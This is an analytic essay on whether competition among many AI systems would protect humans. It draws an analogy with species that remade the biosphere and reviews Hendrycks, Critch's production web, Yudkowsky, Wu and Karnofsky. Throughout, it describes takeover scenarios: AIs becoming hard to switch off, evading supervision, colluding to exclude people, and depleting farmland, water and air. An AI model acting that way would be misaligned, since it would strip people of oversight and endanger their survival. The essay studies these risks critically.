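# Competing species that remade the biosphere as an analogy for rival AI systems

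## What the analogy claims and how it could support a conclusion

The analogy with competing species is a reply to the hope that rivalry among AI systems would keep people safe. People who worry about powerful AI often picture one system outgrowing all the others and taking control. Some of them, and some of their critics, are therefore reassured by the prospect of many AI systems with similar strength and different aims. Each system would have reason to resist any other that tried to take over, so their efforts would largely cancel out. The reply is that, in natural history, competitors have changed the world for third parties without any of them winning.

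Versions of the hope rely on different mechanisms. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed giving AI systems separate identities, so that people can hold each one to account, and then setting them against each other on people's behalf, as clients already do with lawyers in court. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, cites markets, science, democracy and sport as further precedents, but adds that somebody has to make the rules, because competition without regulation soon breaks down. In Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, the mechanism is deterrence. A superintelligent system holds back from a bid for domination because the others might destroy it, much as nuclear powers hold back from a first strike. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* treats civilization as a superintelligence that already serves human interests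 through voluntary cooperation, and favours building on it over replacing it with a single dominant AI. For Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, much depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If it is not, a large enough share of well-behaved systems could contain and shut down a rogue one, as societies contain their criminals. But Beren also warns that competition might push the whole population of AI systems away from human interests, which is the worry the analogy starts from.

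The reply is that competition among powerful groups does not necessarily protect third parties. Microbes that release oxygen competed with each other for light and nutrients, and together they filled the air with a gas that was poisonous to many organisms of the time. Invasive plants and animals compete with each other in the places they reach, and native species still decline there. Human groups have fought each other throughout history, while people spread over the continents and many other species died out. Rival AI systems might likewise block each other's bids for supremacy and still make the world suitable for themselves but not for people. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI’s* (2022) similarly argues that a better balance of power among humans does not help chimpanzees much.

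### Optimizers, rivals and bystanders

An optimizer is anything that reliably pushes the world toward some outcomes rather than others, whether or not it has a conscious aim. Bacteria, companies and chess programs are all optimizers. The definition is broad because a narrower one would exclude microbes from the comparison. Its drawback is that it groups a cell that cannot foresee anything with a system that might predict a harm and avoid it. Rivals are optimizers that compete with each other for resources or control. A bystander is a party outside that competition whose living conditions the rivals change.

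Rivals with unrelated aims can still change the world in the same direction, because energy, materials and continued operation are useful for almost any final aim. Writers on AI call these instrumental goals. For example, a system that proves theorems and one that sells shoes both need electricity. The common component of the rivals' effects is the part that points in the same direction for all of them. The opposed component is the part that works against the other rivals and can cancel out.

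Two social media companies competing for the same teenager's evening are an everyday example. Each app's notifications draw her away from the other app, and if the companies are equally good at this, her time splits about evenly between them. These competing pulls are the opposed component. Both apps also draw her away from sleep. This pull is the common component, and the lost hours add up because neither company gains by sending her to bed. Competition can even enlarge the common component, because platforms that refuse addictive methods lose out to platforms that use them, according to TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. How much harm this has done is disputed, but the structure of the example does not depend on the amount.

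Mutual cancellation may therefore work for the opposed component and still fail overall if the common component is large. Bayesian Investor describes what full cancellation would require. If people built an astronomical number of AI systems with equal bargaining power, each with its own random mistakes about what people value, the mistakes would cancel out and the systems' consensus would match what people want. This works only if the mistakes are uncorrelated, which Bayesian Investor thinks is wildly optimistic. Systems trained similarly on similar data would probably share many of their errors, and shared errors belong to the common component.

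The harm can reach a bystander in three ways. A waste by-product can harm it, as oxygen did. Drawdown uses up what the bystander needs, as when an introduced weed takes water that native seedlings need. Direct taking kills or seizes the bystander, as hunters do. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give nearly the same list of ways one species can drive another extinct: competition for resources, hunting and over-consumption, and changes to the climate or to the other species' niche.

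Richards and colleagues drew up the list in 2023 to deny that any of its three items applied to AI. People supply AI systems with their energy, materials and chips, AI cannot physically hunt anyone, and data centres do not build themselves. These facts reflect AI's dependence on people, which can change. Richards and colleagues grant that a superintelligent AI might find humans superfluous if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and the logistics between them all ran without people, though they do not expect this in the foreseeable future. Their list is therefore likely to stay relevant for longer than their conclusion that it does not apply to AI. Bayesian Investor suggests waste heat as a possible by-product. It is a small issue today, but a large enough population of AI systems would warm the Earth to a point that restricts biological life.

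Rivalry affects the three routes differently. A bystander threatened by direct taking may find a protector, since a rival that benefits from keeping the bystander alive has a motive to guard it. Nobody has such a motive when waste spreads evenly, as a gas or heat does. A rival that cuts its own output bears the whole burden of the cut but shares the benefit with its competitors.

### How an argument from analogy works

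As Easwaran remarks in a review of the philosopher Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and people typically use them on subjects they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. The future of competing AI systems is such a subject, so it helps to know what separates a good analogy from a bad one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Bartha, 2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. A source domain *S* resembles a target domain *T* in certain known respects, and *S* has some further feature *Q*, so *T* has *Q* as well, or something like it. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets may have inhabitants, because they orbit the Sun as the Earth does, several have moons, and all turn on an axis.

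The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such arguments out in a table with a column for each domain. Similarities and differences run across the rows. Causal relations run down each column. For rival AI systems the table looks roughly like this:

| | Competing organisms (source) | Competing AI systems (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Need energy and materials | Need electricity, chips and buildings |
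| Known similarity | Compete for limited supplies | Compete, along with their makers, for users, money and computing power |
| Known difference | Spread by natural selection, without foresight | Spread mainly because people choose to copy them |
| Known difference | Often had no need of the bystander | Depend on people for power, parts and repair |
| Inferred similarity | Jointly changed conditions against a third party | May jointly change conditions against people |

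Counting the rows that match does not show whether an analogy supports its conclusion. Swans of the same colour and line segments of the same length obey the same formal rules of sameness, but that is no reason to expect equal lines to gather in groups as swans do. A closer resemblance can even suggest the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold.

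Hesse required a causal link in the source between the known similarities and the inferred one, and required that no essential part of that link be known to fail in the target. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's view, that analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha considers her conditions a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity, though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and attraction to metal points. Bartha's two looser conditions are that the source shows a clear connection between the known similarities and the inferred one, and that there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent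 it.

For competing species, the connection would have to be something like this chain: the rivals share a need; meeting it changes the surroundings; no rival gains enough by holding back, and nobody outside the contest can make them hold back; and the bystander cannot adapt or leave in time. A difference between organisms and AI systems is critical if it breaks one of these links and hardly matters otherwise. Microbes consist of cells and AI systems run on chips, which by itself breaks no link, but people also choose which AI systems to copy, and that may well break the third. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, compares this selection to domestication, in which breeders can favour docility. However, it accepts that AI systems which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

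The analogy does not depend on intelligence, unlike the better-known "second species" argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* starts from the claim that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive abilities, and infers that a more capable "species" would take control from humans. One objection on the same page is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths and have not obviously dominated them. That objection does not apply to the microbes. Richards and colleagues give another example that fits the analogy. The spread of land plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and is a suspected cause of a mass extinction that eliminated about three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They use the example to show that superior intelligence does not determine which species drives another extinct. It also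 weakens any reassurance based on AI systems being less intelligent than people.

### Illustration, possibility and frequency

Writers use natural cases for different purposes, and a case that suits one purpose may be useless for another. Some writers only want to make an idea vivid. Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, likes the second species argument as an "intuition pump" but says it is very far from airtight. Such an illustration doesn't need evidence about causes, but it also can't serve as evidence.

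A case can also prove that something is possible. If rivals have even once ruined conditions for a third party while competing, then rivalry does not inherently protect third parties. One sound example therefore refutes the crudest form of the hope that rivalry between AI systems will protect people. It does much less against careful forms, which don't claim that rivalry protects people under all conditions. Brin asks for competition under rules, and Beren's containment of rogue systems depends on the balance of attack and defence. A proof of possibility in nature also doesn't automatically carry over to AI, because the links of the causal chain still need counterparts there. If they have plausible counterparts, the conclusion is that the danger deserves investigation. Bartha distinguishes "plausible" in this sense, meaning worth investigating, from "plausible" as a degree of probability.

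Using the analogy to estimate a probability requires evidence of how often such things happen, and this is the hardest use to get right. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an optimistic estimate. It argues that many analogies exist and that the question is how likely each one is relative to the others. People keep bees for mutual benefit, mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Relations like these vastly outnumber catastrophes, the essay argues, so relations between humans and AI will probably turn out like them. But this result depends heavily on which cases are counted. Most ocean species have had too little contact with people to test the relation either way, and species that died out before anyone described them are left out. The essay also concedes that indifference has been bad for many rainforest species. A better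 estimate would use only cases in which competitors became powerful enough to alter conditions over a wide area, but nobody has compiled a list of them.

The examples on the other side are also a selected sample. The rise of oxygen, invasive species and the extinctions around human expansion are famous because they ended badly for some species, and the rise of oxygen is close to a single event. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often such outcomes occur, but they can still show that the outcomes are possible and let us study the mechanism.

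### Four questions for a natural case

How much a natural case can contribute depends on what the rivals competed for, which effects they all had, whether one species without rivals would have done the same, and who lost and gained.

The object of the competition matters because it shows where the rivals' common effects came from. Rivals that compete for something a bystander also needs will harm the bystander by depleting it, even if they produce no waste. If the bystander has no use for it, they can harm the bystander only by another route, and the case has to include that route. Separating the rivals' common effects from their opposed ones also guards against counting any damage near a contest as damage caused by it.

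Casual versions of the analogy leave out the comparison with a species that has no rivals. If a lone species would have changed the world just as much, then competition failed to protect the bystander but did not make matters worse, and the case gives no reason to prefer one AI system to many. If a lone species would have stopped earlier or gone more slowly, competition was itself a cause of the harm. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes a scenario of this second kind for AI, in which competition between states leads one of them to take over another and perhaps, eventually, to dispense with its own humans. It is also possible that a lone species would have done more damage, in which case rivalry gave partial protection. Brin sees a monolith as the alternative to many AI systems, and evidence that many are dangerous does not show that one would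 be safer.

Bystanders are rarely all affected in the same way. Oxygen harmed organisms that could not tolerate it, but animals cannot live without it. A case in which some third parties did well should reassure people only if they resemble those parties in what they need to live and how fast they can adapt. With AI, the division between losers and gainers might also fall within humanity, between people who own the competing systems and people who only live alongside them.

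## The case that rival AIs would jointly remake the world against people

The second species argument predicts that people will lose control to more capable AI, as other animals lost it to people. AI Impacts includes a version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines the gorilla problem.

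One objection on the same page is that humans may owe their position more to culture than to individual intelligence, because they communicate and store knowledge outside any one person's head. This is a fair response to the fear of a single clever machine. It is weaker against a large population of AI systems that pass on what they learn, because such a population would have something like a culture too. Still, the argument treats all AI systems as one species, so it leaves open what would happen if they competed.

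### How competition could select harmful AI designs

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armies may make natural selection a dominant influence on which AI systems exist. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Here, an organism or system is "selfish" if it behaves in ways that help its own information spread, often at the expense of others, whatever its motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both, but it bears the ant no malice. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is also selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of humans.

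Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of them mentions genes. AI development plausibly meets all three. Companies adapt systems to different tasks, they build new systems from old code, data and architectures, and they copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes. For a trait that copying preserves exactly, it reduces to

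Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait a design has, *w* is how many copies the design leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if designs with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The trait then becomes more common, whether or not anybody wants it to.

A careless AI design can spread widely with only a small advantage, if the advantage lasts. Suppose that 1% of the AI systems in use have a careless design, and that in each round of copying, each of them leaves 10% more copies than a careful system does. After about 48 rounds, half of all systems would have the careless design. If companies replaced their systems every month, that would take about four years.

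Such an advantage might come from looser rules and less supervision. Hendrycks compares a system told "never break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has every option the first has and a few more, so it will generally do better for its owner. Owners also save money by supervising less. After months without a mistake, a company stops checking its advertising system's work, then gives it vaguer instructions, and eventually lets it control bank accounts and hire and fire staff. Companies that refuse to loosen their control lose business to competitors that have loosened theirs.

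Armies face a harsher version of the same pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they hold back while the enemy goes ahead. Commanders who think they are fighting for survival may well accept the 10%. If the enemy's commanders reason the same way and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one army loses control is 19%, although neither side would have taken its risk without the threat from the other.

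Hendrycks expects separate lineages of AI to arrive at similar traits, as separate branches of animal life arrived at eyes and teeth. Useful systems will spread, and so will systems that only seem useful. A system built into a company's daily operations will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Systems that gain influence and resources serve their owners better, so they spread further. Because of these shared traits, rival systems would have some effects in common. For example, two companies' systems may work against each other in the market while both become harder to turn off.

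The three conditions support this conclusion less than Hendrycks suggests. He writes that they move AI risk from speculation to a question of degree, but he also shows that they hold for languages, musical genres and car designs. They establish that some traits will spread, but not which ones. If customers dropped every system that deceived them, the covariance between deception and copying would be negative, and deception would become rarer. Hendrycks replies that people can only select against deception they notice. Volkswagen, for example, fitted its cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, so the tests failed to select against cars that polluted on the road. His reply is good where harm is hard to see, but weaker where customers bear the harm themselves and can tell which product caused it. Another objection is that people breed AI systems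 much as they breed dogs. Hendrycks answers that a choice forced on a company by its competitors is effectively natural selection.

### Fitness convergence and the comparison with invasive species

Much earlier writing on AI risk relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different final aims come to share instrumental goals, such as securing electricity. Hendrycks replaces this with what he calls fitness convergence, in which the final aims themselves become alike. If some AI systems can edit their own values, those that care about their own spread above all else will tend to outcompete those that give up some of it for beauty or friendship. After enough competition, the survivors will value only their own spread.

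Instrumental convergence requires a planner that can work out which means would serve its aim, but selection requires only copying and unequal success, which is why it also applies to microbes. Fitness convergence in the full sense is further from the natural cases, because it requires systems that rewrite their own values and then deliberately pursue their own spread, which no microbe does. The natural cases can therefore support the claim that competition spreads traits without foresight, but they don't show that AI systems would come to care only about spreading.

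Hendrycks also uses competition to rule out some older predictions. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. He argues that such a system would do badly against rivals that lacked such a senseless obsession. Hoarding power can also fail, because an agent may do better by giving some of its resources to offspring that then help each other. This is slightly at odds with his own list of traits he expects to spread, which includes seeking power. The common component that remains is more basic, namely that successful systems will use more energy or that their information will take up more room in the world.

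A value that costs little to keep can survive a great deal of peaceful growth. Suppose that most AI-run businesses reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the difference on people. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, the generous business has grown about 6,900-fold and lost only 31% of its original share of the economy. The value is in more danger in a war or a scramble for territory, where a small early lead may decide who gets anything. The strength of fitness convergence therefore depends on which kind of competition AI systems would face, and Hendrycks gives no estimate of this.

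Near the end, he warns of AIs that "act as an invasive species". He means that AI would stop evolving on human terms and that people would become "a displaced, second-class species". The comparison is mostly about speed. A human generation takes decades, while several generations of AI might fit into minutes, so people would be the slower, native species. But he describes no actual invasion and doesn't ask what the invaders did to the natives or to each other, so the phrase illustrates his conclusion without adding evidence for it. A table contrasts the older view, "fanatical optimizer destroys us", with his own, "Evolutionary forces erode us".

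### Companies that use up what people need

Hendrycks explains why harmful systems might spread but says less about how they would make the world unlivable. Critch (2021) tells a more concrete story, which he calls the production web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

The scenario begins when competing technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. The software can take over most of the managers' work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Before long, largely automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mainly with each other. Other firms, whose robots can build almost anything, join them, and one firm develops software that improves the management software. This web of firms can now run without input from outside. Nearly all the human workers leave, with generous payoffs.

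At first people benefit, because the firms sell them a flood of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what is happening because the firms have replaced ordinary banks with faster digital currencies. The courts are little help, since antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with their own survival, the facilities are well defended, people depend on them for basic needs, and the firms no longer need to please anybody. The firms eventually deplete or destroy "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines".

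Critch's examples of resources that people need and machines don't are farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. The oxygen example reverses the ancient case, in which microbes added oxygen to the air and poisoned organisms that could not tolerate it. Critch's machines remove oxygen instead. If they consume it, this is drawdown, although Critch's word "destroyed" could also cover pollution. Critch doesn't say how the oxygen would be lost or how much. The atmosphere holds so much of it that farmland and clean water would probably run short long before it did, so oxygen is best read as an extreme example. Neither Critch nor Hendrycks uses the ancient rise of oxygen as a precedent for AI, and there seems to be no careful published argument that does.

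In the production web, people lose influence gradually, without anyone seizing power, as each firm hands another decision to software to keep up. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. To make the same point about AI, he retells his story with different details but the same ending. In one version, firms automate engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand better reports, but countries with loose rules attract the firms and grow richer, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance.

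Critch chose the same ending each time he retold the story, so the repetition is not evidence that the ending is robust. The variants do show that he thinks the cause is competitive pressure to produce. They also suggest what he thinks would help. In his view, making each AI system care about human survival is valuable but probably insufficient, and societies also need to lower the pressure and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other.

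The story is weakest in its account of the owners. Shareholders need breathable air, so a company that served them well would spend whatever it took to preserve it. In Critch's telling, the firms' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that their makers tuned for productivity. The systems therefore fail to do what their owners want, and the owners also fail to coordinate with each other. These failures could be connected if, for example, a board stopped its regular reviews of an automated chief executive because they slowed the company down. Every board would prefer that all boards kept their reviews, but none would want its company to be the only slow one. This explains how boards could lose control, but it doesn't fully explain why they would all stay silent once the air or water began to run out. If AI advisers could forecast the disaster honestly, the owners would have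 strong reason to act together before it arrived.

Critch compares rival AIs with a single system, a comparison that casual versions of the analogy leave out. He accepts that a single AI could also cover the Earth in factories, but thinks this is more likely with many rivals because competition selects for those that produce faster. In his account, rivalry is itself a cause of the harm. This is reasonable if a lone system would have no reason to hurry, but one that sought unlimited production would not need competitors to make it expand quickly.

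### A deal between rivals and a joint side effect

People who expect rival AI systems to harm humanity often have one of two scenarios in mind. The rivals might make a deal that leaves people out, or they might make no deal and together ruin conditions for people as a side effect of competing.

In points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that creating many equally powerful AI systems with different goals would not save us, because they would cooperate well enough to act as one. In the ideal case, each system reads the others' code to check what they intend, and they then adopt a shared goal that gives each at least as much as it could expect from fighting. People have no readable code to offer and could not reliably check anyone else's, so they would have no place in the agreement. Even machines would face practical obstacles, since a system might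 show its rivals code that differs from what it runs, and systems produced by training may have no clearly written goal to merge.

Rivals needn't be generally at peace to agree at somebody else's expense. European empires fought each other repeatedly and still divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America between them. A people outside Europe would have been disastrously wrong to expect the rules of peace between European states to protect it too. But colonization also did harm that nobody negotiated, since diseases from Europe killed great numbers of people in the Americas.

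In the slow versions of Critch's production web story, the damage is a joint side effect. In the fastest version, three automated organisations build factories that build more factories, and they agree to split the Earth and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. The agreement only settles where each organisation expands. People die because each organisation then uses up its own sector, and they would presumably have died without the agreement too, unless a war between the organisations had stopped the factories first.

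Hendrycks leans towards the view that harm to people would be a side effect of competition between AIs rather than the result of a deal. He points out that selfish agents need not collude, because an agent may do better by competing with a rival that carries very different information. But he also expects AI systems to favour other AI systems over people, which would make a deal easier.

The cases of microbes and invasive species are relevant only to the joint side effect. Bacteria and weeds cannot negotiate, so their history is not evidence about whether AI systems would reach a bargain or keep it. Obstacles to such a bargain also do not answer the ecological analogy, because showing that rival AIs will never trust each other would not show how much land, water and energy they would use.

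The two dangers also call for different precautions. If the danger is a deal between AI systems, it helps to keep them from communicating freely and to give them reasons to report each other. If it is a joint side effect, these measures might do nothing, and an agreement between the rivals could even solve the problem. In Hendrycks's example, each fisher gains by catching as much as possible, though none wants the fish to disappear. An agreement to catch less would prevent that, but fishers too suspicious of each other to make one would wipe out the fish.

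### What the position has to assume

The case for a joint side effect depends first on the rivals needing some of the same things. Their combined use must also be large compared with the supply, or its waste must build up faster than the surroundings can absorb it. A shared need for electricity and land isn't enough, because people also use both without ruining one another. The case also depends on machines being able to do without some of what they ruin. If Critch's factories needed clean air, every firm would lose something as the air got worse, so they would all want it clean, even though each might prefer that the others pay for cleaning it.

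The rivals must also be able to manage without people. Hendrycks argues that cooperation in return for favours lasts only as long as both sides have something to offer. People seldom cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to give them, and he thinks advanced AI systems would likewise come to gain little from cooperating with us. Kinship wouldn't protect us either, since people treat cows badly despite being more closely related to them than to any AI. In the same paper he lists political parties among the things that evolve by selection, and says that many such things pose no comparable danger because they cannot exist without humans. By that standard, AI systems become dangerous in this way only when they no longer need people to supply their chips and power. Whether and when that happens depends on developments in factories, mines and robots, which the logic of natural selection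 can't predict.

Finally, nothing outside the competition can be strong enough to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by AI Impacts, asks why chimpanzees never flicked the off switch on humanity, and answers that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. In the production web, the switch is out of reach because people rely on the automated firms for what they need to live. A government that shut the firms down would have to fight its own population as well as the machines.

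It is hard to say how likely governments are to let matters get that far. A few states hold most of the power to regulate the leading AI companies, and their leaders would die along with everybody else. States with nuclear weapons have so far avoided destroying each other, which is encouraging. They have done much worse at cutting carbon emissions, where the harm arrives slowly and many countries must share the cost. The production web looks more like emissions, at least until its last stage, because people would get cheap goods for years before noticing any damage. If governments failed, a balance of power between AI systems or continued trade with people might still set limits.

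Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He wants companies and states to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure, and he suggests a coalition of AI systems and people that would restrain any system trying to exploit the rest. He warns that such a coalition could turn against people, but he thinks one dominant AI may well be more dangerous than several with different goals.

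## The case that rivals leave room for third parties

Wild species compete all the time, and most of the species around them survive. Human rivals also settle far more disputes than they fight over. People who expect competing AI systems to leave room for humanity rely on facts like these. They also hope that the systems would restrain each other and that people can defend themselves in ways no other bystander could.

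### Coexistence in nature

In a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards and colleagues describe species as a web of mutual dependence with no top or bottom, and they reject the picture of evolution as a battle that the strongest species wins. They think natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between species. They expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, between AI systems and people because AI systems depend on people. They compare this dependence to people's need for the plants that make oxygen.

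Mutualism can develop even between animals that could hurt each other. In Ethiopia, wolves wander among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. The usual explanation is that the monkeys' presence helps the wolves find rodents, while the wolves keep other predators away. A wolf that ate a young gelada might lose a reliable hunting ground for the sake of one good meal.

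When two groups have little to offer each other, avoiding a conflict often takes less effort than winning it, as with people and jellyfish. Destroying a hostile group also tends to get harder as it goes on, because the survivors hide and fight back. Some optimists add that greater ability would not make an AI system more likely to attack, because the ability that made it easier to destroy people would also make it easier to avoid them or work with them.

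That last argument works for a deliberate choice between attacking and avoiding, but bystanders often suffer without anyone making such a choice. A logging company with better machines clears more forest, and the beetles there lose more of their home, without the company ever deciding whether to attack them. Greater ability makes such side effects larger, so being ignored is safe only while the other party stays small or has little effect on what the bystander needs.

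The claim that nature is mostly peaceful also suffers from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a process only by the cases that survived it. The species in a long-lasting ecosystem can coexist because those that couldn't have died out. Suppose a new predator reaches 100 islands and wipes out the native bird on 60 of them. A visitor who studies the predator and the remaining birds a century later will find 40 cases of coexistence and none of destruction.

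Biologists know of some losses because they have earlier records. Lake Victoria has lost hundreds of species of cichlid fish, and Guam has lost most of its forest birds. Someone seeing either place for the first time today would still find animals living alongside each other and might not realize that any species were missing. Similarly, most start-ups fail, so a survey of existing companies makes newcomers' chances look better than they are.

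Survivorship bias makes the optimists' count unreliable, but it doesn't show that destruction is the usual result. The 60 islands are invented, and the famous losses are also a selected sample. A fair count would have to start before the newcomers arrived and follow every native species, including those that vanished.

The essay's account of extinction also implies that cooperative species can cause extinctions. Richards and colleagues say that changes to the environment cause most extinctions, and a species can cooperate with its partners while changing the environment for everyone else. Most land plants live in partnership with fungi, yet the essay gives the spread of land plants as its example of a suspected cause of mass extinction. So even if AI systems were highly cooperative, people would need some reason to expect to be among their partners.

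### Old ways of living that survive new ones

The Scientific American essay on evolution and AI offers a different reason for hope. For most of the Earth's history, life consisted mainly of single cells. Animals and plants evolved new ways to live, such as burrowing through sediment, but some bacteria still live much as they did before, and others have moved into the guts of animals. AI systems might likewise take up new ways of living and leave people theirs. Machines need neither oxygen nor organic food, so perhaps they could mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us.

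Bacteria, however, are unusually good at surviving change. Many can reproduce within hours, and together they tolerate a very wide range of conditions. People take decades to grow up and need breathable air, fresh water and a steady supply of food. We also know only that bacteria survived as a group. Microbes rarely leave identifiable fossils, so nobody knows how many kinds died out.

It is also unclear whether machines' different needs would make people safer. Two parties that eat different foods have no reason to fight over food. But, as in Critch's story, a machine that has no use for clean air has no reason of its own to keep the air clean. For example, a machine has no use for a farmer's wheat, but its owner may want the field for solar panels.

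Yudkowsky argues against the idea that AI systems would leave the Earth alone because space is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. To leave a gap for the Earth, it would have to give up about 0.000000045% of that light. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not hand $77 to a stranger merely because he would never miss it. A superintelligence would likewise leave the gap only if it wanted the Earth to have sunlight.

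Yudkowsky is right that needing few resources to save people does not make anyone save them, but it helps if anyone cares at all. A superintelligence willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people would be offering twice what it needs to leave a gap for sunlight. If there were several superintelligences, a generous one would also give up far too little to be at a disadvantage. But it would have to stop all the others from blocking the light, and that could take much more than giving up the light itself.

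Competition could also take away support that people already had, even if nobody dislikes them. In the Scientific American essay's scenario of rival states, AI runs both countries and people no longer contribute much to either economy. The country that devotes itself to its people's every wish falls behind the one that spends more on resources and technology.

The danger depends on how much the support costs, as it does with the business that spent a little of its income on people. The example therefore gives more reason to doubt that people would live in a paradise than to doubt that they would survive, unless the two countries are so evenly matched that a small expense decides a war.

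### Many powers in balance

People might also be safe because no AI system could overpower the rest. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, compares a world ruled by one AI system with a world in which several systems have different goals and none can destroy or control the others. It concludes that people are better off with several systems in the best, worst and intermediate cases.

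In the worst case, AI systems enslave people, later lose interest in them, and then eliminate anyone who gets in the way. Nothing could stop a single AI system from doing this, but if there were several, one might calculate that the end of humanity would benefit its opponents more than itself, and interfere. The systems might also be too busy with each other to bother with people, who could use the time to recover. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman profits.

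In the best case, all the AI systems want to help, but a helpful system can still misunderstand what people want. A system told to make everyone happy might drug them. If a single system ruled, it could do this to the whole world, whereas several systems could agree on rules beforehand and punish any system that broke them. In the intermediate case, some systems support people and others don't, so people can ally with those that do.

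This argument is reasonable for deliberate attacks but much weaker for slow harm that all the systems cause together, because no rival has a motive to stop it. In the later stages of Wu's worst case, the AI systems do not care whether people die of famine or disease. The proverb is not much comfort either, since the fisherman is stronger than both animals and can carry them home, while people in Wu's worst case are weaker than any of the AI systems.

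Wu also argues that as people keep choosing the systems that perform best, the goal of not being switched off may grow stronger in all of them, making the rival systems similar and therefore evenly matched. But systems that all resist being switched off would all work against the people trying to do it, even if the systems disagreed about everything else.

Energy use is another example. Wu estimates that AlphaGo, a program that beat leading players of the board game Go, drew more than 164,000 watts in 2016, while a human player's brain uses about 20. Wu argues that such high energy demand would stop any one system from racing ahead. It would not necessarily limit the combined energy use of many systems, which could take a great deal of electricity that people also need. The ratio comes from a single program on old hardware, so it should not be applied to later systems.

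Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, answers the argument from balance in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He accepts that spreading AI among many companies and governments would guard against many dangers from new technology. But if the AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to work together, the contest would be between all the AI systems and all the people, no matter which company or government ran each system. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first system with human-level abilities could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earned money to rent more computers.

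Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems would cooperate with each other, so his reply will not persuade anyone who expects them to remain rivals. But the total resources they use matter even if they are rivals. Ten data centres that draw water from the same river lower it by the sum of what they take, whether or not their owners cooperate. Wars between the owners might reduce that total by putting some data centres out of action, and under certain conditions one competitor does help a bystander by holding back another. Otherwise, someone would have to limit what all of them take, and a balance of power does not guarantee that anyone can.

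### Bargaining instead of fighting

Unlike the microbes that oxygen killed or the moas, giant flightless birds that people hunted in New Zealand, humans can object, negotiate, see trouble coming, make threats and promises, and pass laws. Because humans can also use language, some comparisons with other animals are too gloomy. According to a common saying about AI, we don't trade with ants, so a far more powerful AI would not trade with us. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, rejects the usual explanation that ants have nothing to offer. She thinks the main obstacle is that we cannot tell ants what we want or what we would give in return, whereas an AI system could tell us both.

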